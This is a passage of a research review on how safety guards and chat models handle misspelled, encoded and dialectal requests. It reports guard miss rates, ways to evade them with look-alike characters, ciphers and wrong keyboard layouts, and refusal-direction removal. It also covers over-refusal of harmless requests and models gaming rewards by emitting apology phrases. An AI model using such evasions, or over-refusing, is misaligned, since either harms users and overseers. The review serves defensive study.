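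| Russian in Latin letters | "privet" for "привет" | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | "ghbdtn" for "привет" | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewriting | mornin all | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Writing in capitals more than tripled the guard's false alarms, even though it changes none of the words and people often do it by accident. Russian speakers also often forget to switch the keyboard from English before typing in Russian, and more than a quarter of harmless requests typed this way set off the guard.

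Informal rewriting caused by far the most misses. Its absence from the training data does not fully explain this, because capitals were also absent and caused few. Informal wording leaves fewer fixed phrases for the guard to recognise. It may also have changed the meaning of some requests, making their original labels wrong.

The developers had trouble reducing false alarms and misses together. Another round of training lowered false alarms on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout from 26.2% to 22.2% but raised misses on altered harmful requests from 9.7% to 11.6%, so they did not adopt it. On a subset of the tests, a larger model with 32 billion parameters wrongly flagged 82.7% of harmless requests in the wrong layout, compared with 25.3% for the small guard.

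Other guards responded to the alterations differently. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 8% of harmful requests in their original form and 15% after alteration. Llama Guard 4's miss rate fell from 38% to 16% after alteration, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. The odd text seems to have made it more likely to flag requests, whether harmful or harmless, although some of the rise in false alarms comes from the different mix of harmless requests.

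These comparisons favour HiveTraceGuard-Pro, because Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test set and used it during development. The guard did worse on other tests. It wrongly flagged 35.6% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, compared with a median of 10.0% among 35 guards, so it may rely heavily on alarming words in English. On a small held-out set of Russian replies, it flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones, including 22 of 40 refusals. The guard received each reply without the request that prompted it.

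### Training a guard to state the intent

A guard can also write down what it thinks the user wants before it chooses a label. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,275 difficult English prompts, and human annotators wrote a one-sentence intent and a harm label for each. The most successful training method was a form of reinforcement learning in which a model with 8 billion parameters produced some reasoning, an intent and a label. Its reward was a product of four parts:

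*R* = *R*_format × *R*_label × *R*_length × *R*_intent

The whole reward is zero if the label is wrong. Otherwise, it depends on whether the stated intent is similar in length to the human one and matches it in meaning, as judged by another language model.

On five public benchmarks in ordinary text, the guard trained with the intent reward had an average F1 of 0.836, compared with 0.818 when the reward checked only the format and label, and 0.809 for the best existing guard. The 95% intervals for the two versions of the reward overlap slightly. The intent reward raised F1 on *XSTest* from 0.904 to 0.958 but lowered it on another benchmark from 0.833 to 0.808. These averages don't show the false-alarm rate separately.

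Because of the extra reasoning, this guard took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5 for a simpler version that was trained with supervised fine-tuning and writes only the intent and label.

Stating the intent correctly did not guarantee the right label. The simpler version flagged several harmless requests that the reward-trained version did not, although both wrote nearly the same intent. It had identified the intent correctly but still reacted to alarming words. Ferrao and colleagues did not test altered spelling, so it remains unknown whether the human-written intents would also help a guard with noisy input.

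### How a layer changes what the model's own training can do

Most chat models already refuse some requests, and a layer in front of the model can strengthen or weaken that ability. Rewriting can help by turning unfamiliar forms into plain text, which the model learned to judge during safety tuning. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results for Tülu-3-8B, converting bold Unicode letters perfectly to ordinary ones could more than double the model's refusals of harmful requests written in them.

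The same repair can also remove a cue that the model was using. Mistral-7B refused far more requests in look-alike characters than in plain text. Restoring plain text could therefore let through more than half of the harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. It would also end almost all refusals of harmless requests, and the harm gap would widen slightly. These estimates assume that the layer also removes the template around the encoded text.

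Ahmed and colleagues' preprocessor detects certain strings of meaningless noise but leaves them in place, because they help the classifier recognise a suspicious prompt. This is reasonable for long strings that hardly anyone types by accident, but treating capitals or typing errors the same way would penalise ordinary users.

As with fixed-rule normalisation, the system may check a different text from the one the model answers. Suppose a user types "how do i klil a python proces" and the rewriter produces "How do I kill a python?" The check may then block a question about a computer program because the rewritten version is about killing an animal. If the rewriter instead leaves out the part that makes a request harmful, the check may let the request through. SAID and the Structure Rewriting Guardrail both carry this risk, because they check a rewritten text and then pass on the original.

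A check on the model's answer avoids part of this problem because it examines what the user is about to receive. Developers can also combine a guard with a probe that reads the main model's activations. Ferrao and colleagues mention deployments that do this, including one described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The probe works from the same input as the model and can use whatever the model has recovered from it, but it shares the weaknesses of harm probes on noisy text.

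### The arithmetic of layered checks

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a guard misses 20% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the model behind it fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones. The system stops a request if the guard flags it or the model refuses it.

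A harmful request gets through only if both layers miss it:

*P*(both miss) = *P*(guard misses) × *P*(model misses, given that the guard missed)

If a guard misses 20% of harmful requests and the model misses 10%, both miss 2% (0.20 × 0.10) when their errors are independent. If the guard also misses every request that the model misses, both miss 10%, and the guard adds no protection.

A harmless request is blocked if either the guard or the model wrongly rejects it. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, the model wrongly refuses 4%, and their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96) = 8.8%. If the model wrongly refuses only requests that the guard also flags, the combined rate is 5%.

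| Illustrative rates | Guard alone | Model alone | Both, independent errors | Both, errors on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 5% |

Shared errors therefore let more harmful requests through but cause fewer wrongful refusals of harmless ones. Real systems will usually fall between these cases. If the model misses 30% of the harmful requests that the guard missed, 6% get through, three times as many as under independence. Noise can easily cause such an overlap, since a guard and a model with similar tokenizers and training data may both fail to read the same alphabet.

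In the results from Broomfield and colleagues, GPT-4o alone answered 44% of the harmful requests, and the rewriting check alone missed 14%. If these errors were independent, both layers together would miss about 6%, which matches the observed 6%. Their false-alarm rates of 13% and 6% would combine to about 18%, close to the observed 17%. The two layers therefore seem to have made largely independent mistakes even though both used GPT-4o, probably because it judged the request in two different forms. The rates are averages over two image formats, so the match could partly be a coincidence.

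Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5 in ordinary text also suggest that a deployed classifier can stop harmful requests that the model itself does not refuse. Counting the classifier's blocks widened the harm gap, which could happen only if the classifier had stopped some of these requests.

When harmful requests are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, the illustrative system with independent errors stops 98 of them and also blocks about 8,800 harmless messages. An operator could instead block a message only when both layers flag it, for example by sending everything the guard flags to a slower second check. With independent errors, that would reduce false alarms to 0.2%, or about 200 messages, but it would miss 28% of the harmful requests.

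## Training models to recognise requests across spellings and encodings

Training could teach the main model to judge a misspelled or encoded request as it judges the same request written plainly, whereas filters and rewriters leave the model unchanged. Some of the benefit of ordinary safety tuning already carries over to unusual text, though this isn't a goal of the tuning.

### What ordinary safety tuning does for encoded text

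Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training, using prompts in plain text and prompts in look-alike characters. They put the look-alike prompts inside their template, which includes a notice that the text is encoded.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful requests refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
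| Plain text: harmless requests refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain text: harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alikes: harmful requests refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alikes: harmless requests refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alikes: harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall between the two gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38) in look-alike characters. The training clearly improved behaviour on encoded requests, but it improved plain ones by about the same amount, so the shortfall hardly changed. The encoded gap widened because the model answered more harmless requests, as it did in plain text. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.94, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), so a test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement.

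This result comes from one recipe for one family of models, so it leaves open whether other training could close the shortfall. Only the look-alike characters passed the check for repeated text at every stage. The recipe's harmless contrast examples were meant to reduce over-refusal in general, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any training designed for encoded text.

The shortfall also changed between training stages. Preference optimisation raised the harm gap much more in plain text than in encoded text, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 0.17 in encoded text and only 0.01 in plain text. With 100 requests of each kind, these changes are uncertain, but the shortfall doesn't look fixed. Qwen2.5-7B also had almost the same harm gap in the bold alphabet as in plain text, so the shortfall can be small for at least one model and encoding.

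The final Tülu model refuses 94% of harmful requests and 48% of harmless ones when they are written in look-alike characters. For the gap between these rates to match the gap in plain text, the model would need to refuse only 14% of harmless requests while still refusing 94% of harmful ones. The template caused most of this model's loss in the earlier comparison, so harmless requests inside such templates, paired with helpful answers, would be an obvious addition to its training data.

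### Adding altered examples to the safety data

The simplest method is to alter the request in an existing training example and keep the response. "Which doctor treats an earache?" becomes "Which doctro treats an earache?", still paired with advice about ear specialists. Altered harmful requests likewise stay paired with refusals. Developers must check that the alteration has not changed the meaning, as replacing "week" with "weak" can, and that the old response still fits. If the task is to count the letters in a word, for example, a typo may change the right answer.

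If only the harmful training examples are altered, a model could learn to refuse anything harmful or altered, rather than only harmful requests.

| Request | Correct response | "Refuse if harmful" | "Refuse if harmful or altered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Plain, harmless | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Altered, harmful | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Altered, harmless | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

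Without the last row, both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss does not favour the first. The second may even be easier to learn, because a model can detect odd characters without decoding them. A few altered harmless examples may not be enough. If 95 of every 100 altered examples are harmful, refusing all of them is correct 95% of the time. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, it is correct half the time, and the model has to use the content to do better.

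Even with balanced data, a model may learn to recognise only the alterations in its training set. Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety tuning on one linguistic form may not extend to close variants. A fair test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests, altered in ways that developers kept out of training.

### Harmless examples with the same words

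A model trained on altered harmless examples can still react to alarming words in the decoded text if none of the examples contain such words. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. It also addresses dependence on the chat template.

Their method first finds the words that most affect a refusal. It replaces each token *x*ᵢ of a harmful request with a neutral mask and measures how much the probability of the original refusal changes:

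*S*(*x*ᵢ) = | average over *t* of [log *p*(*y*ₜ | masked request) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | full request)] |

Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the refusal, and the model also receives its earlier reasoning and the preceding refusal tokens. The score is averaged over three versions of the template so that it doesn't depend on any one format.

GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing the highest-scoring words, and another model writes a helpful answer. For example, if a harmful request contains "vulnerability", GPT-4o could write a harmless one about repairing a vulnerability in one's own software. These examples are added to the training data.

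The last part of the method blocks the model's attention to the chat template and trains the model to give the same safe response it gives when the template is visible. During reinforcement learning, this training uses only responses that pass a safety check, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat unsafe ones.

The table shows results for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters. The safety figure is the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely according to Llama Guard. The over-refusal figure is an average over *XSTest* and two other sets of harmless prompts.

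| Training | Handled safely | Over-refusal | Average loss of safety without the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 46.4% | 1.7% | 1.2 points |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 74.3% | 6.5 points |
| Full DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 31.0% | 3.6 points |
| Without the harmless contrast examples | 99.3% | 70.0% | 2.6 points |
| Without the template training | 98.4% | 28.7% | 12.9 points |

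The harmless examples account for almost all of the fall in over-refusal, while the template training makes safety less dependent on the format. The full method lowered over-refusal from 42.3% to 20.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 34.0% to 18.7% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These rates are much lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but all three models still refused more harmless prompts than they did before the safety training.

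Including harmless contrasts at all reduced over-refusal more than choosing their words carefully did. With supervised fine-tuning alone, contrasts built around random words lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, and those built around high-scoring words lowered it to 28.0%. The choice of words mattered more for safety, as the share of harmful prompts handled safely fell from 90.2% to 80.2% with random words but only to 85.9% with high-scoring ones.

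The 7-billion-parameter model's training history also suggests that shortcuts can develop one after another. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's dependence on the template grew in the first 40 steps. That dependence then shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which Liu, Sun and colleagues interpret as a shift towards reacting to alarming words. After about 100 steps, the reward was so close to its maximum that it provided little signal for further improvement.

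The main experiments don't misspell or encode the requests. Removing a chat template tests one kind of dependence on format, but doesn't show whether the method would help with a misspelling like "doctro" or a cipher. Applying the method to noisy text would require harmless contrast examples that contain the same alarming words, misspelled or encoded in the same way.

### Consistency training

Consistency training compares a model's behaviour on two versions of the same request and penalises differences between them. In general, the loss is:

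*L*(θ) = *L*_safety(θ) + λ × average of *D*(*p*_θ(· | *x*), *p*_θ(· | *x̃*))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* is a request in canonical text, and *x̃* is an altered version with the same meaning. *L*_safety is the ordinary loss for wrongly refusing or answering. *p*_θ gives the model's probabilities of refusing and answering, *D* measures how much these probabilities differ between *x* and *x̃*, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

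For example, *D* could be the squared difference between the two refusal probabilities. If the model refuses a harmless question with probability 0.1 in plain text and 0.9 with look-alike characters, *D* is 0.8² = 0.64. *D* falls to zero whether both probabilities become 0.1 or both become 0.9, so the consistency term alone doesn't favour the correct decision. The training signal for that has to come from *L*_safety or from a reference known to be reliable.

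The penalty should usually apply to the model's decision whether to help rather than to its exact response. A model should be willing to proofread both "I love my neighbours" and "I lvoe my neighbours", but it should correct only the second.

#### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used the model's own response to a plain request as the training target for an altered version of that request. The alterations mostly add distracting text or change the framing. For the refusal experiments, they kept only harmful requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in altered form, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model.

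On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, this reduced the rate of harmful answers on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse substantially more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a predictable risk because every training pair ended in a refusal. The researchers expected mixing in suitable harmless examples to solve the problem, but they didn't test this. The way they selected the final model also contributed, since some other settings did less damage to helpfulness but gave smaller safety gains.

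A second version made the model's activations on the altered prompt resemble those on the plain one. Gemini's harmful-answer rate was 38.1% with this version, compared with 5.7% with the first, but it answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts instead of 75.5%. Each figure is an average over two test sets. The harmless sets contained only 191 prompts in total, so the difference in harmless prompts answered is imprecise.

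The activation method compares only the tokens the two prompts share at the end. This works when someone adds text before a request but is less suitable for noisy input. A typo near the end of a message leaves few matching tokens after it, and encoding the whole message may leave only the chat template's closing tokens to compare. Training on responses avoids this restriction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the internal comparison to feed-forward activations and attention weights.

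#### Learning from new responses

Fixed target responses can also encourage a model to memorise the wording of its training examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model write a new response to the altered request at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request and scores every token of that response:

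δₜ = log *p*_student(*y*ₜ | *x̃*, earlier tokens) − log *p*_frozen(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

Training reduces the average of δₜ, which makes the student less likely to write tokens to which the frozen copy assigns low probability. For example, if the student refuses an encoded question about earache, the frozen copy, which receives the question in plain text, would give the refusal a low probability. Training would then push the student towards answering. This should work for noisy text as long as the original model handles the plain version correctly.

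The researchers tested the method on rewordings of 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Three models gave harmful answers to between 32% and 38% of these before training, and to at most 1% afterwards. Fixed responses worked almost as well, at 0% to 4%. But with fixed responses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on three general benchmarks. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability. In a harder test, an attacking model adapts to each defence. The paper gives conflicting figures for this test, so it is unclear how large the new method's advantage is. Neither test used misspelled or encoded requests.

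#### Keeping the reliable version fixed

A penalty that treats both versions equally can make performance worse on the one that the model already handles well. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain this using the expected loss on each version, here *R*_reliable and *R*_other. A symmetric penalty is proportional to:

(*R*_reliable − *R*_other)²

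If *R*_reliable is lower, the penalty can shrink either because *R*_other falls, as intended, or because *R*_reliable rises. Anchor Invariance Regularization prevents the second by treating *R*_reliable as a constant when calculating the penalty's effect on the weights, so the penalty can change only the model's behaviour on the other version.

The reliable versions, or anchors, are questions a program can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. The other versions are open-ended and need another language model to judge the response. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, then counted a group of prompts as correct only if the model handled every version correctly.

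| Training | Safety groups correct, familiar prompt styles | Safety groups correct, unfamiliar prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| With the symmetric penalty | 35.4% | 8.8% |
| With the fixed anchor | 84.6% | 60.8% |

The symmetric penalty did worse than no penalty, as the argument implies. The group score, which counts a group only if the model gets every version right, is much stricter than average accuracy. GPT-5.2 handled 85.1% of the unfamiliar safety prompts correctly, but got every version right in only 26.5% of the groups.

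In another test, the researchers replaced the judge for open-ended responses with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to produce the phrases without becoming safer according to a stricter judge. With the fixed anchor, the model also earned the crude reward, but it became safer according to the stricter judge. Reliable training signals on one version can therefore partly make up for poor signals on another.

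For noisy text, the canonical version would be a natural anchor, because its meaning is clear and existing tools can judge the response. Wang, Yao and colleagues did not test this. Their safety prompts came from a collection of harmful requests, and their main results include no over-refusal rate, so the high group scores don't show whether the model could also recognise harmless requests in unfamiliar styles.

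Consistency training can also strengthen a fault the model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that this training suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The paper recommends repeating safety tests after consistency training.

### Stating the request before deciding

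A model can also learn to restate a request in plain language before it decides what to do. For "Which doctro treats an earache?", the training target might begin "The user wants to know which doctor treats an earache", followed by a decision to answer. The loss has two parts:

*L* = −log *p*_θ(*s* | *x̃*) − log *p*_θ(*d* | *x̃*, *s*)

Here *s* is the correct statement of the request and *d* is the correct decision. The first part trains the model to recover the request, and the second trains it to judge the request. Writing the statement puts the request into canonical text, which developers can inspect to see where an error began.

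However, the decision still depends on *x̃* as well as *s*. A model can restate the earache question correctly and still refuse because of the odd characters, just as one of Ferrao and colleagues' guards flagged requests after correctly stating their harmless intent. Hiding the original text during the decision would prevent this, but the model could then not check its restatement against the original.

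There is little direct evidence on whether this approach helps with noisy text. The closest example comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, who rewarded their models for writing out reasoning before answering. In one case, a user who wants to expose water pollution asks for a fake official report. The model separates the legitimate goal from the deceptive method in its reasoning, then suggests lawful steps instead.

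But writing out its reasoning does not guarantee that a model attends to intent. The comparison model that scored 13.7% on unfamiliar safety groups appears to have received the same reward for writing out its reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 model that refused 74.3% of harmless prompts after ordinary reinforcement learning also reasons before it answers. Training probably has to combine restating the request with harmless contrasts and a penalty for inconsistent decisions.

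### Spreading refusal over several pathways

In many models, removing a single refusal direction from the activations stops most refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that a model should have several independent ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when one fails.

Their method runs for up to ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the activations together with all the directions found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. For an activation **h**, the removal is:

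**h**′ = **h** − **QQ**ᵀ**h**

The columns of **Q** are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far. With one direction, this is the same removal operation used to test refusal directions. On harmless requests, nothing is removed, and a second loss keeps the model's output close to the original model's.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, so the trained model had other ways to refuse, although the last five directions were almost inactive on ordinary and disguised harmful prompts. In a version that removed only the latest direction in each round, the rate of harmful answers reached 97%.

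Training reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of disguised request. The best competing method reached 2.1%, which is not clearly different. The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, but this figure combines ordinary instructions with *XSTest* prompts. Over-refusal increased on *XSTest* alone, where the average share of prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%.

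The change in over-refusal varied widely between models. After training, Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more of the harmless *XSTest* prompts, while Llama 2 7B went from answering 72% to 46%. Each result comes from only 50 prompts. The training data included 200 others from the same test set, so over-refusal might be higher on harmless prompts that are less like the training data.

Gemma 2 2B answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts when trained without the loss on harmless requests, compared with 94.5% when that loss had twice its usual weight. The rate of harmful answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

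Unlike the other training studies here, Coalson and Hong's study tested noisy text. It used base64, ROT13 (a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places) and text without vowels, as in "th sn rss" for "the sun rises". After training, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. Almost all of the drop came from the text without vowels, where the rate fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. For the two encodings, the rate was already close to zero before training, possibly because the models couldn't read them.

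A further test made thousands of versions of each harmful prompt by randomly changing characters, and counted the prompt as a failure if any version received a harmful answer. The failure rate fell from 98% to 14% for Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% for Gemma 2 2B, although two competing methods did slightly better on Gemma. Neither test included harmless requests with the same changes, so a model that had learned to refuse all such text would also have scored well.

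## Misspellings and dialect from ordinary users

Most noisy text comes from people with nothing to hide who type quickly on a phone, spell in a second language, write as they speak, or dictate. Safe behaviour towards them includes recognising emergencies as well as declining harmful requests. A model can miss the danger in "my dad cant breth an his lips r blue" or refuse a harmless question like "how do i kill hed lice". It can also correct a word wrongly and answer a question the user didn't ask.

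### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

The most direct evidence comes from Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*. They took patients' questions from a set of synthetic cancer cases and from Reddit, and changed the form of each message while keeping the medical facts. Four models answered, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, also labelled each answer for whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or similar resource.

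Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers also asked the original questions again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed when the form of the message changed than when the message was repeated exactly. A reduction in care is "wrong" if a clinician had judged that the patient needed the care.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home | Wrongly no longer advised to see a clinician |
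|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Expressive wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Typing errors often changed the advice, but they led the models to wrongly recommend less care less often than any other alteration did. Lower case and expressive wording caused more of these errors, although neither makes words hard to read, so failure to recover the words can't be the main explanation. Expressive wording had this effect even though it added words such as "wow" and "really", which one might expect to make a complaint sound more urgent.

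The paper's overall averages are less reliable than these rows. It reports that wrong advice to manage at home rose by an average of 4.1 points, but the rises for its nine alterations average 3.6. It also lists 208 messages in one place and 225 in another, and only some of them had a clinician's assessment. A program inserted the typing errors, so the results may not hold for mistakes made by people writing in a second language.

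In a separate test on about 1,300 diagnostic cases, typing errors lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the model received the whole case at once and by 6.5 points in a conversation of several turns. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' claim that conversation amplifies the problem. Every alteration lowered accuracy by a similar amount, between 5.2 and 9.1 points. Models may be sensitive to almost any change, or something in the procedure may have lowered all the altered scores.

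A companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), gave the same messages to four models and 36 medical students. Changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. The models were also more cautious overall, recommending self-care far less often. A model can therefore recommend too much care on average and still, because of how someone writes, recommend too little for them. The study did not include typing errors, and the students often disagreed with one another.

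### Accounts in a patient's own voice

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who describes symptoms through family and tradition. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patient voices. The gap was not clearly smaller in larger models.

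In one case, the clinical version says the patient has no hallucinations, while in the patient's version he says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the patient's wording, eight of eleven models chose a type of dementia known for visual hallucinations. Every word was spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector would not have helped.

The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details. The generator also used a setting that makes its output more varied. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that none explained the gap, but they do not claim that voice is the only cause.

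A model can also assess a danger consistently and still give different advice. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model rated the severity between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended an emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Stating that the patient was in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points, so the model had apparently guessed the patient's location from the language. The study covers only one set of symptoms and varies the language rather than the spelling.

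### Messages written in distress

There is less evidence about crisis messages. A search found no study comparing the same crisis message with and without misspellings, though one may exist.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) provides the closest material, a set of 900 synthetic crisis messages. Language errors appear in 56.6% of them and in 55.3% of the accompanying non-crisis messages, so a filter can't detect a crisis from errors alone. These similar rates don't show whether errors make a crisis harder to detect, which would require comparing versions of each message with and without errors. Slang or masked wording appears in only 8.6% of the crisis messages, or about 77, spread over nine kinds of crisis.

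Slang poses a particular risk when a system corrects spelling. Some people write "unalive" to refer to suicide. If the corrector's vocabulary lacks the word, it may delete two letters and produce "alive", which removes the sign of danger before a crisis filter checks the message.

Models have difficulty with crisis messages even in tests that don't examine spelling. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that every model it tested gave the most harmful or inappropriate replies to messages about self-harm, followed by messages about suicidal thoughts. Refusal rate is a poor measure here because a reply of only "I can't help with that" counts as a refusal but leaves the person without support. A test needs to check whether the reply recognises the urgency and directs the person to help.

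Hospital records provide indirect evidence that detectors depend on local wording. Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, compared emergency department notes from two hospitals because programs that detect self-harm well in one hospital often do worse in another. The notes covered the same main themes, such as self-poisoning, but differed in their wording and in which words were most useful for prediction. Clinicians wrote these notes, so they are weak evidence of how patients write in distress.

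### Refusals and false alarms by dialect

The clearest comparison of dialects is *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which tested the safety filters of image generators with 23,080 paired prompts in five English dialects. NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often when they were in dialect. LatentGuard flagged toxic prompts more often in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged them less often. The largest difference was 28 percentage points. A control with typing errors indicated that the filters were reacting to dialect features and not just to unfamiliar text. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter that handles typos well will also handle dialect well, or that all filters err in the same direction.

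Results for chat models are less clear. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 sentences about topics such as politics and religion. They wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, or had the user state an identity in standard English. They conclude that dialect makes the model much less likely to refuse.

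Gemma avoided the task, usually by asking for more text, 630 times when the user said he was a Black man, 116 times when the user wrote in AAVE, and 16 times when the user wrote in Singlish. It did so 95 times when the user wrote in standard English and stated no identity. Gemma therefore avoided the task far less often with AAVE than with a stated Black identity, but no less often than with standard English alone. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals were explicit policy refusals, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgments of harm. The other model they tested, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

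*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a small dialect difference in how often Llama-3.1-8B refused to judge people's character from their tweets. The model refused 42% of AAVE prompts and 39% of standard English ones, usually because it objected to profiling people. After training intended to make its judgments fairer, those rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%, which made the AAVE rate almost twice the standard English rate. Two other models refused almost no prompts.

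A preliminary experiment, *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), found nearly identical safety scores for AAVE and standard English in Qwen2.5-14B. It used only a few prompt pairs and did not measure refusals directly. None of these three chat studies compares matched harmful and harmless requests in each dialect, so they can't show whether dialect changes the harm gap.

Training may contribute to differences in how models treat dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) studied reward models, which score answers during a chat model's training, and found that they gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. This preference concerns the style of the answer, and it is not yet known whether it also affects refusals.

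### Correcting a word or asking about it

Suppose a user types "Can I drive after taking hydralyzine?" and means hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that can cause drowsiness. The typed word is two letters away from "hydroxyzine" but only one from "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. For illustration, assume that 70% of people who ask this question about either drug mean hydroxyzine, and that the one-letter mistake is ten times as likely as the two-letter one. The probability that the user meant hydralazine is then:

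(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.81

A corrector that picks the most likely word chooses hydralazine, and it will be wrong about 19% of the time. If it makes the change without telling the user, the user may receive advice about the wrong drug and not notice, because the names look alike.

The model could instead ask, "Do you mean hydroxyzine, for itching or anxiety, or hydralazine, for high blood pressure?" If the user can answer reliably and the chance of a wrong correction is 0.19, asking is better whenever a wrong correction would be more than about five times as bad as the extra question (1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3). For "doctro", where that chance might be one in a thousand, a question would only annoy the user.

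The model can also state its assumption and then answer, which lets the user spot a mistake without an extra exchange. If both readings lead to the same advice, it doesn't need to ask. In an emergency, it should give the urgent advice first, such as telling a user whose father has blue lips to call an ambulance before asking about spelling.

Haq and Saldías count a request for more information as a refusal because it makes the user do extra work. That is too strict when a drug name is ambiguous, but a model that questions dialect speakers more often than others about equally clear messages gives them worse service.

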